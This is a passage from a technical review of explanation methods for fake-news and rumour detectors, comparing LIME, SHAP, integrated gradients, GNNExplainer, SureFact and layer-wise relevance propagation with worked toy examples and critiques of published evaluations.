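Deleting a word to score it also requires choosing how to replace it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes several options, such as inserting a mask token, blocking attention to the word while keeping the other words' positions, and averaging over substitutes that a language model proposes. The altered text may be unlike anything in the detector's training data, so the score may reflect the text's unfamiliarity more than the word's importance. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) measured how often this happens in language models that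 write text word by word. In some settings more than 90% of the masked texts were out of distribution, and in others almost none were. The ranking of explanation methods also changed with the replacement. A team that can still change how the detector is trained can reduce the problem by including masked words in the training data, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes.

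### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes many words at once and fits a simple linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it, and Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the default text version does:

1. It draws a random number $k$ between 1 and $d$, the number of distinct words, then picks $k$ words at random and deletes every occurrence of them.
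2. It runs the detector on what is left and records the output $y_i$.
3. It gives the sample a weight $\pi_i$ that falls as more words are missing.
4. After 5,000 samples, it fits a weighted linear regression from the presence of each word ($z_{ij}$, 1 or 0) to the outputs.

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-k/d})^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \pi_i\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|^2$$

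The coefficients $\beta_j$ are the word scores, and $\lambda$ is a small penalty on large ones. The bandwidth $\nu$, 0.25 by default, determines how quickly the weights fall. This default is only loosely local, because a text with half its words removed, which is about average for the samples, still gets a weight of 0.50.

LIME gives "breaking" a score of 1.56, "strict" 0.36 and each account 0.29 when applied to the logit of the invented detector, with the default weights and enough samples to make random variation negligible. LIME normally works on probabilities, but using the logit makes the methods easier to compare. Its linear model has no term for "A and B both present", so the regression spreads that effect over all the words and accounts. Widening the bandwidth until all samples count equally raises each account's score to 0.47, although the detector hasn't changed.

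Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their examples, the score of the word "came" is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tried five bandwidths on film reviews. Faithfulness scores ranged from 67 to 79, and the default bandwidth scored 74.

Sampling adds further variation. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, varied only the number of samples, between 1,000 and 7,000, and compared the explanations with those from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 82% and 84% on two collections of text and 71.5% on film reviews, and it was lower for longer texts. *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) calls LIME relatively stable, but its simulation tested whether the weighting arithmetic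 magnifies small changes, so it doesn't rule out variation from the random choice of samples. Running LIME twice with different random seeds is an easy way to see how much of a highlight stays the same.

LIME needs only the detector's outputs, and Mardaoui and Garreau prove that it gives meaningful scores for linear models and simple decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. They used 5,000 samples to explain a random forest's prediction in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining a large image network's prediction took about ten minutes.

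### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Applied to a detector, they add the inputs one at a time in every possible order and average what each input contributes when it arrives. With $N$ as the set of all $d$ inputs and $v(S)$ as the detector's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

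The invented detector's four inputs can be added in 24 orders. Account A comes before B in 12 of them and adds 0.8. In the other 12 it adds nothing, so its average is 0.4. B gets 0.4 for the same reason. "Breaking" always adds 1.5 and "strict" always adds 0.3. The scores now sum to 2.6, the whole difference in the detector's output between the empty and the full input.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) call this property local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property and also meet two other conditions: missing inputs score zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

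The exact calculation needs an output for every subset of the inputs, which means 262,144 runs for an eighteen-word tweet. Lundberg and Lee therefore introduced approximations under the name SHAP. One of them, Kernel SHAP, runs the same kind of regression as LIME but with the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

With four inputs, each subset of one or three inputs gets a weight of 0.25, and each subset of two gets 0.125. A nearly empty text therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME gives nearly empty texts very little weight.

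The uniqueness proof doesn't specify what it means for an input to be absent, and the scores depend on that choice. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe problems with two ways of filling in absent inputs. One is to use values that fit the inputs still present. This requires a separate model of how the inputs relate, and it can give credit to an input the detector ignores because that input predicts one the detector uses. The other is to fill them in independently, as Kernel SHAP does. This creates combinations that don't occur in the data, such as a day-old account with 50,000 posts, and the detector's behaviour on them affects the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminate on real data but whose Kernel SHAP scores make them look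 fair. Outside auditors who examine a company's detector through its public interface could be misled in the same way.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly. Gradients take little computation, but at the full input of the invented detector, the gradient for account A is $0.8 - 0.8B = 0$. The plain gradient therefore fails to show the accounts' influence, as leave-one-out does.

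Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which represents the absence of information, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, $x_i$ is one number in a word's vector, and the word's score is the sum of the results over that vector. With the empty input as the baseline, the gradient for account A is $0.8 - 0.8\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the actual input, which averages 0.4 over the whole line.

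The exact scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, so users can check the approximation by comparing the sum of its scores with this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the difference. If the sum is further off, users need more steps. With five steps, their approximation gives each account in the invented detector 0.32 and a total of 2.44, about 6% short. With twenty steps, each account gets 0.38 and the total is 2.56.

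| Input | Leave-one-out | LIME | Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "breaking" | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "strict" | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Account A | 0 | 0.29 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Account B | 0 | 0.29 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 2.50 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here because the detector is simple. They disagree on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of 0 and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

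The baseline is the most common source of error in integrated gradients. An all-black image is a natural baseline for a picture, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend vectors of zeros, and *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) also considers mask tokens, padding tokens and an average word vector. The baseline should produce an output close to zero, and which one does so depends on the model. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), 50 mask tokens gave an output of 0.08 and 50 padding tokens gave 0.69. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024), which studies a search-ranking model, found that padding worked much better than zeros, leaving 21% of the original signal where zeros left 67%. Users should therefore run the baseline through the detector first. If an "empty" post already scores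 as fake, the word scores explain only the difference between its score and that of the real post.

### Redundant evidence

Account A's leave-one-out value of zero and its Shapley value of 0.4 are both correct. Leave-one-out measures how much the classifier's score changes when only A is removed, while the Shapley value averages A's effect over cases with and without B. But neither number shows that the two accounts together contribute 0.8. A moderator who sees 0.4 next to account A might expect the score to fall if A had never shared the post, but it would stay the same.

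Researchers disagree about whether redundant inputs should score zero or share the credit. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that zero is the right score for an input if removing it wouldn't make the model less accurate, and finds it debatable whether sharing the credit solves the problem. *MinShap* (2026) likewise points out that an input can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the others are known.

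Sharing the credit also becomes more misleading as the number of duplicates grows. Suppose a third similar account retweets the post, and any one of the three is enough to add the 0.8. Each now gets 0.27 and ranks below "strict", even though together the accounts matter more than twice as much. With 40 such accounts, each would get 0.02 and none would appear in a short list of highlights. Kumar and colleagues prove a related result, that counting an exact copy of an input as a separate input changes the other inputs' scores even when the model effectively stays the same. This matters for misinformation detectors because a post can easily have dozens of retweeters with near-identical profiles, or several phrases that all convey urgency.

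The remedy is to score groups. If A and B are treated as one unit, leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give that unit a score of 0.8. Someone has to choose the groups, for example by grouping accounts with similar profiles, and different choices will produce different explanations.

### A comparison on fake-news networks

Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, compared LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on two networks that read only an article's text. One was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and the other was a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short phrases. Both took the first 750 words or so of each article. The articles came from the ISOT dataset, which contains 21,417 true articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from sites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable.

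The first test of an explanation, usually called comprehensiveness, replaced its highest-scoring words with padding and measured how far the classifier's output fell. The second, usually called sufficiency, kept only those words and padded everything else. A further test removed the top words one after another, averaged the drops in output, and counted how many removals it took to flip the label.

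| Network and method | Drop without the top words (higher is better) | Drop with only the top words (lower is better) | Average drop over successive removals (higher is better) | Removals to flip the label (lower is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.441 | 9.85 | 24.3 |
| LSTM, LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.440 | 9.65 | 4.4 |
| LSTM, SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.473 | 9.47 | 4.7 |
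| CNN, integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 | 4.78 | 0.2 |
| CNN, LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 | 4.95 | 0.7 |
| CNN, SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 | 4.93 | 1.3 |

SHAP did best for the LSTM and integrated gradients did best for the CNN on all four measures. Siwek and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every network and that the differences within each network are moderate.

The paper doesn't compare the methods with randomly chosen words, so the figures in the table can't show whether any method beats chance. It also doesn't report error margins, the number of top words or the number of articles. The flip counts are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 articles per network.

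Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Each drop is defined as a fall in the probability that an article is *true*. That probability starts near zero for an article confidently labelled fake and can barely fall, so an average drop of 0.650 would be impossible if half the sample were such articles. For LIME on the LSTM, removing all the top words lowered the probability by 0.007, while the average drop along the way was 0.440. Either the probability fell a long way and then recovered, or the two measures used different articles, numbers of words or calculations.

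The methods also ran with different settings. SHAP used only 100 altered versions of each article, fewer than the number of words in a long article, while LIME used about 1,000. Integrated gradients used padding as its baseline, and the tests also replaced words with padding, which may have helped it. Siwek and colleagues acknowledge that padding can produce unnatural text and distort the results, particularly for the LSTM. Their experiment is a reasonable argument for testing several methods on one's own detector, but weak evidence for choosing SHAP or integrated gradients without testing them first.

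### Detectors built on language models

Many newer detectors adapt a pretrained language model, and running a large one thousands of times per post takes a lot of computation. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, train a small network to imitate LIME or SHAP by predicting each word's score from the vectors that the language model has already computed for the post. They tested it on four classifiers, including two fake-news detectors based on the language model RoBERTa. For each task, collecting LIME or SHAP scores for 800 or more texts took one to three hours, and fitting the network took another six.

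On the smaller models, PLEX then explained a short text in about half a second, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME and SHAP with only 256 altered texts. Removing up to four of PLEX's top words lowered accuracy about as much as removing LIME's or SHAP's. On the emotion classifier, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but only about half of their top three words matched, so a display that highlights three words would often differ between the two methods. A model trained to imitate LIME or SHAP is also trained on any errors they made in explaining its training texts.

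*What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) learns a mask that multiplies each word's vector by a single number to reduce the influence of unimportant words. The method had the common problem of representing missing words, since a completely masked text still produced a classification when it should have produced none. Applying the mask a second time, to the language model's output, solved this for some models.

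Some detectors are chatbots that read a post and write a verdict, and their operators may not provide probabilities or gradients. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores whole sentences without either. It tests the scores by having the model write again, first from only the selected sentences and then from everything else, and checking which version still supports the original statement.

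Operators can also ask the chatbot what it relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether such statements correctly report if a piece of information influenced the answer. Leaving out information that influenced the answer counts as an omission, and naming information that didn't counts as a false attribution. A model scores 0.50 by design if it always names the information, never names it, or guesses. A detector could therefore list its reasons fluently and still score no better than chance.

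### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Runs for an 18-word tweet | Runs for a 750-word article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Output scores | 19 | 751 |
| LIME | Output scores | 5,000 by default | 5,000 by default, possibly too few |
| Shapley values | Output scores | 262,144 if exact | Approximation only |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300, with gradients | 20 to 300, with gradients |

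Integrated gradients are a sensible default for a team that has the detector's weights. The computation they need hardly depends on the number of words, and the completeness check catches numerical errors. The team should try at least two baselines, then delete the top-scoring words to check whether the detector's output falls.

An auditor who can only send in posts and read the scores can start with leave-one-out for texts as short as a tweet. Deleting every pair of words as well takes another 153 runs and would catch pairs like accounts A and B. For long articles, it makes sense to delete whole sentences first, then score the words in the few that matter. This takes far fewer runs than LIME's default and keeps the altered text more natural. If the detector returns only a label, a single deletion will often leave it unchanged, so the auditor has to look for the smallest set of deletions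 that flips it.

Speed matters most on a live platform, where highlights have to appear with the label. An imitator like PLEX may be fast enough, but someone needs to regularly compare its highlights with those from slower methods on a sample of recent posts. An audit or a disputed removal can usually wait a few minutes, long enough to run two methods and delete suspected duplicates as a group.

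## Scoring accounts, posts and spreading paths

Deleting an account or a post from a graph neural network's input changes more than deleting a word from a tweet, which leaves the other words in place. Each account or post is a node that passes information, called a message, to its neighbours in every round of updates. Deleting a node therefore changes its neighbours' vectors and, in the next round, the vectors of their neighbours.

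An explanation of such a network can highlight nodes, links, node features such as an account's age, or a subgraph (a group of nodes and the links between them). The scores depend heavily on how "removing" one of these is defined.

### Ways to remove a post

Suppose a source post S has two replies, A and B, and B has one reply, C. Each post has a single number as its feature: 0 for S, 6 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. One round of updates replaces each post's number with the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. The score for "fake" is the average of the updated numbers over all the posts.

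| Change to the graph | S | A | B | C | Score for "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.125 |
| Set B's feature to zero | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Cut the link between S and B | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Delete B but keep C | 3 | 3 | – | 0 | 2.0 |
| Delete B and C | 3 | 3 | – | – | 3.0 |

Setting B's feature to zero makes B look like strong evidence for "fake", while deleting its whole branch makes B look like strong evidence against it. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Setting the feature to zero measures what B's content contributed. Deleting the branch shows what the score would have been if B had never replied, since C would then have had nothing to reply to. A moderator who reads that B "contributed 0.875" will probably think it describes the effect of B's reply being there at all, which here has the opposite sign.

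Branches matter in real data too, because cutting a link in a tree disconnects everything below it. *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* (2021) turned FakeNewsNet articles into graphs that many later detectors use. The PolitiFact part has 314 graphs with 41,054 nodes and 40,740 links in total, and the GossipCop part has 5,464 graphs with 314,262 nodes and 308,798 links. In both, the number of links equals the number of nodes minus the number of graphs, as it would if every graph were a tree.

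*FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weakens one message at a time instead of deleting anything. It multiplies the message from one node to another in one layer by a factor below 1, leaves the other messages in that layer unchanged, and records how much the output changes. The messages with the largest effects define a small subgraph, and FSX then gives each node in it a score similar to a Shapley value. The first stage runs a modified network for every link in every layer, although Feng and colleagues describe it as a single pass through the network. For GCAN, with 780 links between accounts, messages in both directions and two layers, this would take 3,120 runs. FSX also records only the size of each change, so a message that counted against the label can rank as high as one that supported it.

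### GNNExplainer's learned mask

Forty accounts can form more than a trillion different groups, so nobody can test them all. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced a method of the same name that searches for a good subgraph by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains neural networks. They define the best subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, as the one that has the highest mutual information with the network's label $Y$:

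$$\max_{G_S} \; MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the network's prediction is certain. $H(Y)$ is fixed once the network is trained, so the task is to find the small subgraph that leaves the prediction least uncertain.

Entropy alone has a flaw as a target, because a subgraph that made the network certain of the opposite label would also score well. The version that Ying and colleagues actually optimise names the label $\hat{y}$ that needs explaining:

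$$\min_M \; -\log P_\Phi\big(Y = \hat{y} \mid G = A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big)$$

$A$ holds the links, $\Phi$ is the trained network, and $M$ holds one adjustable number per link. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each of those numbers to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies each link by the result. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every link a mask value and run the network with the links weakened accordingly.
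2. Adjust the mask to raise the probability of the label $\hat{y}$.
3. Add a penalty for large masks and another for values far from both 0 and 1, and repeat until the mask settles.
4. Discard the links with low values and show the rest.

GNNExplainer can learn a second mask for features at the same time. It replaces a masked feature with values drawn from the data instead of zero, because zero can be a meaningful value. If a detector codes verified accounts as 1 and unverified accounts as 0, setting that feature to zero for an unverified account changes nothing, even if the lack of verification was the main reason for the label.

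A feature mask is readable when the features are profile facts, like the ten in GCAN. Many detectors instead give each node a text vector of several hundred numbers, and knowing which of those numbers mattered doesn't help a reader understand the prediction.

The learned mask keeps links that are enough to preserve the label, which may differ from the links the label depended on. If two accounts are redundant, like A and B in the previous section's invented detector, the size penalty favours keeping just one, and the mask's starting values may determine which. A moderator would then see one account highlighted but not the other, almost identical one. Running the procedure from several starting points would reveal some of these arbitrary choices.

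The final step, producing the displayed subgraph, can also change the result, because the mask is optimised on a graph with many partly weakened links, while the displayed subgraph either keeps each link at full strength or removes it. Developers should therefore run the detector on the displayed subgraph to check that it still gives the same label.

The highlighted links don't have to form a path. Ying and colleagues note that when a neural network labels a whole graph, as most propagation-based detectors do, the explanation may consist of disconnected pieces. For applications that need a connected explanation, such as chemistry, they suggest keeping only the largest connected piece. In a misinformation tool, this would give a tidy spreading path, but it would hide other links that supported the label.

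Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer mainly on artificial graphs in which planted shapes, such as a five-node "house", determined each node's class. GNNExplainer recovered the planted links 17.1% more accurately than the alternatives on average, and 43.0% more accurately on the hardest set. The researchers also applied it to 2,000 Reddit discussions, with users as nodes and replies as links. In question-and-answer threads, it highlighted two or three users connected to many others. The researchers found this sensible because a few experts usually answer most of the questions. The Reddit example is about as close as the paper comes to examining spreading accounts, and it shows only that the highlights are plausible.

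### A detector that selects its own subgraph

GNNExplainer works on a finished detector. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Subgraph Reasoning for Fake News Detection*, built a detector called SureFact that first selects a few subgraphs and then computes the label from those alone:

$$P(y \mid G) \approx \sum_{g_{1 \sim M}} P(y \mid g_{1 \sim M})\, P(g_{1 \sim M} \mid G)$$

Here $G$ is the full graph and $g_{1 \sim M}$ is a set of $M$ connected subgraphs. The graph contains the article's claims, the posts about it, the users who wrote them, and keywords. Selection starts at the article, picks $M$ claims or tweets as seeds, and grows a subgraph around each by adding neighbours. The settings limit the selection to about 64 nodes.

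There are no labelled examples of good subgraphs, so Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the selector tries out subgraphs and receives a reward that depends on whether they lead to the correct label. Before that, they trained the selector to imitate a ranking that spreads importance along the links, so that posts by important users also count as important. Without this earlier training, SureFact no longer beat its strongest competitors. If prominent accounts keep appearing in the selected subgraphs, the ranking may be part of the reason.

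SureFact reached 94.4% accuracy on PolitiFact and 86.6% on GossipCop, against 90.9% and 84.8% for the best competing detectors, so using a small selection of subgraphs didn't make it less accurate than the others in this comparison. The selection also has an advantage over GCAN's highlights as an explanation, because posts outside the selected subgraphs can't enter the final calculation. GCAN uses a plain average, which lets accounts affect the label without appearing in the highlights.

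The guarantee is limited, because unselected nodes can still affect the label by competing for the 64 places and changing which nodes are selected. The selection also doesn't show which of the 64 nodes affected the label most.

Accounts have a particularly indirect role in SureFact, which summarises a subgraph by adding up the vectors of claims, posts and keywords but not users. A user's features enter that summary through the paths that connect two texts, and they can enter again when the detector compares subgraphs. An account drawn in the middle of a subgraph may therefore have had very little influence.

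One user feature is the number of times a user has taken part in discussions of fake news. An account may therefore be highlighted more for its history than for anything it did with the current article. The count has to exclude the article being classified, or the correct label leaks into the input.

Yang and colleagues tested the subgraphs by comparing SureFact's accuracy with that of other detectors when each could use only a limited number of nodes, and SureFact did best. They also asked six people to judge 30 PolitiFact articles from one of three displays: SureFact's subgraphs, the full network, or a list of posts and users from an earlier detector called FinerFact. Out of 60 judgements per display, 49 were correct with the subgraphs (81.7%), 46 with the full network (76.7%) and 44 with FinerFact's list (73.3%). Yang and colleagues mark SureFact's lead as statistically significant, but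 three more correct answers than with the full network is weak evidence for preferring the subgraphs.

Neither evaluation removed the selected accounts to see whether the label changed. According to the survey *Fake News Detection Through Graph-based Neural Networks* (2023), SureFact gives deeper insight into how fake news spreads than detectors that use the full graph. This is true only if the selected patterns are typical of fake news, which high accuracy from a small subgraph doesn't establish.

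### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs neither a learned mask nor repeated deletions. It starts with the detector's score for one label and divides that score among the inputs of the last layer, then among the inputs of the layer before, until it reaches the original features. If unit $k$ has relevance $R_k$, each of its inputs $j$ receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

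$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik} + \epsilon}\, R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the value of input $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight that connects it to $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The shares add up to almost exactly $R_k$, so the total relevance stays nearly constant from layer to layer. This is the basic rule, and LRP has several variants. In a graph neural network, a node's inputs include its neighbours' vectors, so the products also include the link weights.

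In the toy network above, the unaltered score of 2.125 is the average of four updated values, so the updated posts S, A, B and C receive 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.375. The updated value of S was $(0 + 6 + 3)/3$, with two thirds coming from A's feature and one third from B's, so its 0.75 splits into 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. The updated A passes its whole 0.75 back to A's own feature because S's feature was zero, and the updated B and C pass everything back to B's feature. The totals are 1.25 for A, 0.875 for B, and zero for S and C.

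Setting B's feature to zero lowers the score by exactly 0.875, which is B's relevance. LRP matches this test here because the toy network only takes averages, but the two can differ in a real network with nonlinear layers. Even in this simple case, LRP doesn't capture that a post with zero relevance can affect the label just by being in the graph. C has zero relevance, yet deleting it would raise the score from 2.125 to 2.5 because C's feature of zero lowers B's average.

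### From posts to words with CT-LRP

Contrastive Token Layerwise Relevance Propagation (CT-LRP), a method from 2025, extends this calculation to the words of each post. It is designed for rumour detectors that represent each post as a graph node with a text vector. It passes relevance back through the graph network to the posts, then from each post's vector to the words that produced it. Every word in the thread gets a score, so an explanation can highlight, for example, two words in the source post and one in a reply three levels down.

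This solves the problem of unreadable features because people can read words. The numbers in a text vector depend on one another and have no separate meanings, so a mask that picks out a few of them explains little.

The contrastive step compares each word's relevance for the predicted label with its relevance for the other labels. Writing $R_t^{(c)}$ for the relevance of word $t$ to label $c$, the explanation keeps only the words for which

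$$R_t^{(\hat{y})} \geq R_t^{(c)} \quad \text{for every other label } c$$

Suppose a detector labels a thread "false rumour". In this invented example, "police" has a relevance of 0.30 for that label and 0.40 for "true rumour", while "hoax" has 0.25 and 0.05. Ordinary LRP would rank "police" first. CT-LRP drops "police", because it is more relevant to "true rumour", and keeps "hoax". This matters most on collections like Twitter15, which has four classes, because a word about the topic can raise the scores of several labels at once. The drawback is that CT-LRP has to pass relevance back separately for each label.

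### CT-LRP's results

The developers tested CT-LRP on three graph-based detectors and three rumour datasets, using fidelity and sparsity, two standard measures for graph explanations. For $N$ threads, where $f(G_i)_{\hat{y}_i}$ is the probability of the predicted label, $m_i$ is the set of highlighted inputs and $M_i$ is the set of all inputs that could have been highlighted:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(G_i)_{\hat{y}_i} - f(G_i \setminus m_i)_{\hat{y}_i}\Big], \qquad \text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|m_i|}{|M_i|}\right)$$

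Fidelity, like the comprehensiveness test in the previous section, measures how much the classifier's confidence in its label drops when the highlighted inputs are removed. Sparsity is higher when the explanation is shorter. Both measures are needed because an explanation that highlighted every word would have high fidelity but zero sparsity.

One of the detectors was BiGCN, which passes messages both down the reply tree from the source post and back up it. On the Twitter data, its explanations had these fidelity scores:

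| Explanation | Unit removed | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level relevance without the contrastive step | Words | 0.526 |
| CT-LRP | Words | 0.488 |
| Node-level relevance | Posts | 0.081 |

The node-level methods never scored above 0.12 on any detector or dataset. Plain word-level relevance did slightly better than CT-LRP, so the contrastive step didn't improve fidelity here. The most likely reason is that CT-LRP drops words from the explanation, so the test removes fewer of them. A developer might still prefer the shorter list, since it leaves out words that support a different label even more strongly.

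The large gap between words and posts is harder to interpret. Suppose a thread has 20 posts of 15 words each, and each method may highlight 10% of its units. The post-level method chooses two whole posts, which contain 30 words. The word-level method can choose any 30 words in the thread, including all the words in those two posts. If the test blanks out text the same way for both methods, the best set of words can't do worse than the best pair of posts. The comparison therefore gives word-level methods some built-in advantage.

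Deleting 30 scattered words can break sentences in many posts at once, which risks giving the classifier unfamiliar text, as leave-one-out deletion does. Deleting two posts leaves the other texts intact but can cut off the replies below them. In the toy network, this was enough to reverse the direction of the change.

It would be fairer to add up the word scores within each post, remove the posts with the highest totals, and compare the resulting drop with the one from node-level relevance. Removing the same number of random words and random posts would also show how much of each drop comes from removing any content at all.

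The results still give someone building a detector like BiGCN good evidence that its labels depend on particular words, and that showing a few highlighted posts can miss most of what a label depends on. They are weaker evidence that the node-level methods picked the wrong posts, because no short list of posts would score well if the important words are spread across the whole thread.

CT-LRP also can't validate highlighted accounts, because its nodes are posts. GCAN represents each retweeter as ten profile numbers, with no words to score. Adding up the relevance of everything one person wrote in a thread would score that person's posts without accounting for their follower count or account age.

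### Whether the links matter at all

A spreading path can explain a label only if the detector uses the links. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (Karn and Jensen, 2025) checks this by comparing five graph neural networks with a simple network that averages the node features and ignores the links. It uses the PolitiFact and GossipCop graphs, in which one node represents the article and the others represent users who retweeted or replied.

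In their main results table, the simple network reaches 90.8% accuracy on GossipCop, and the graph networks reach between 91.2% and 96.1%. On PolitiFact, the simple network reaches 74.3% and the graph networks between 70.5% and 82.7%, with wide margins of error. Their text gives higher accuracies for the simple network, 93.9% on GossipCop and 80.9% on PolitiFact, and doesn't explain the difference. GCNFN, the best graph network on both datasets, also adds a separate set of text features before its final layers, so the links may explain little of its lead.

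They then rewired the links at random. Accuracy stayed above 90% on GossipCop and, for most networks, above 70% on PolitiFact. When they shuffled the node features between graphs instead, the accuracy of most networks fell sharply. One reason is that more than 75% of the nodes are one step from the article, so a "spreading path" in these datasets is usually a single link between the article and one account.

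This evidence concerns whole datasets. Karn and Jensen trained the networks on the rewired graphs, which shows that a detector can do well without the true links. A detector trained on the true links may still use them for some articles. Anyone who wants to display a path for an article should first rewire or cut that article's links and check whether the trained detector's output changes.

Two of the networks, GCN and GNNCL, kept about 80% accuracy on GossipCop even with shuffled features. Karn and Jensen suspect that these networks used properties of the whole graph, such as its size or density, which correlate with the labels. Highlighting a few accounts can't explain a label based on such properties. If a detector labels an article "fake" because 60 accounts shared it instead of 30, the choice of which accounts to highlight is more or less arbitrary.

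### Highlighted accounts remain untested

Two papers come closest to testing account highlights. In *Who Drives Misinformation?*, Martirano, Scala and colleagues (2025) trained a graph network on PolitiFact and on MuMiN, a multilingual collection of fact-checked claims and the tweets about them. They used GNNExplainer to rank users in two ways, by the total score of each user's features and by the total score of each user's links.

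The two rankings agreed fairly well on PolitiFact (rank correlation 0.638) but poorly on MuMiN (0.184). The top quarters of the two MuMiN rankings shared 30.1% of their users, compared with about 25% for two random rankings. A moderator would never see the choice between adding up features and adding up links, but on MuMiN it largely determines which accounts appear in the list.

Martirano and colleagues judged the rankings by how many other users the top accounts could reach within two steps. This is a sensible measure for studying how information spreads. However, a given list of accounts would get the same score whatever the detector had learned, and an account that reaches thousands of people can still have no effect on the label.

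Martirano and Comito, in *Unveiling Misinformation Spread with Graph Neural Networks*, use the same two datasets and the same two kinds of user score. They also call their method GNNExplainer, but their scores come from integrated gradients, so the name doesn't imply a learned mask. Most of the top 100 users in every ranking had mainly discussed fake news. Martirano and Comito conclude that the method identifies important spreaders and suggest targeting key individuals in sparse networks like PolitiFact.

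The conclusion needs a comparison with randomly chosen users, which they don't report. The precision and recall of their detector imply that more than 90% of the MuMiN claims are fake, so most of 100 random users would probably also have discussed fake news. Users are categorized by the news their tweets discuss, so someone who tweets only to debunk false claims could end up in the "fake" group. Both problems make it unsafe to act against a named person because of the ranking, though neither proves that the ranking is wrong.

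Showing examples avoids some of these difficulties. Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Agnostic and Diverse Explanations for Streaming Rumour Graphs*, retrieve similar past rumours and present them next to the new one. They state that these examples may not have influenced the detector's decision. Past cases may help a moderator recognise a pattern, but they don't show which accounts influenced the label.

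No published study seems to have removed the highlighted accounts from a misinformation detector's input, article by article, and checked whether its output changes more than when random accounts are removed. Computation is unlikely to be the obstacle. GossipCop graphs average 58 nodes, so deleting every account in turn from all 5,464 graphs would take 308,798 runs of a fairly small network, and PolitiFact would take 40,740. Until someone runs this comparison for a given detector, its account highlights are unverified guesses about what the detector used, and a platform shouldn't treat them as evidence against the accounts' owners.

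## Testing a highlight by removing what it points to

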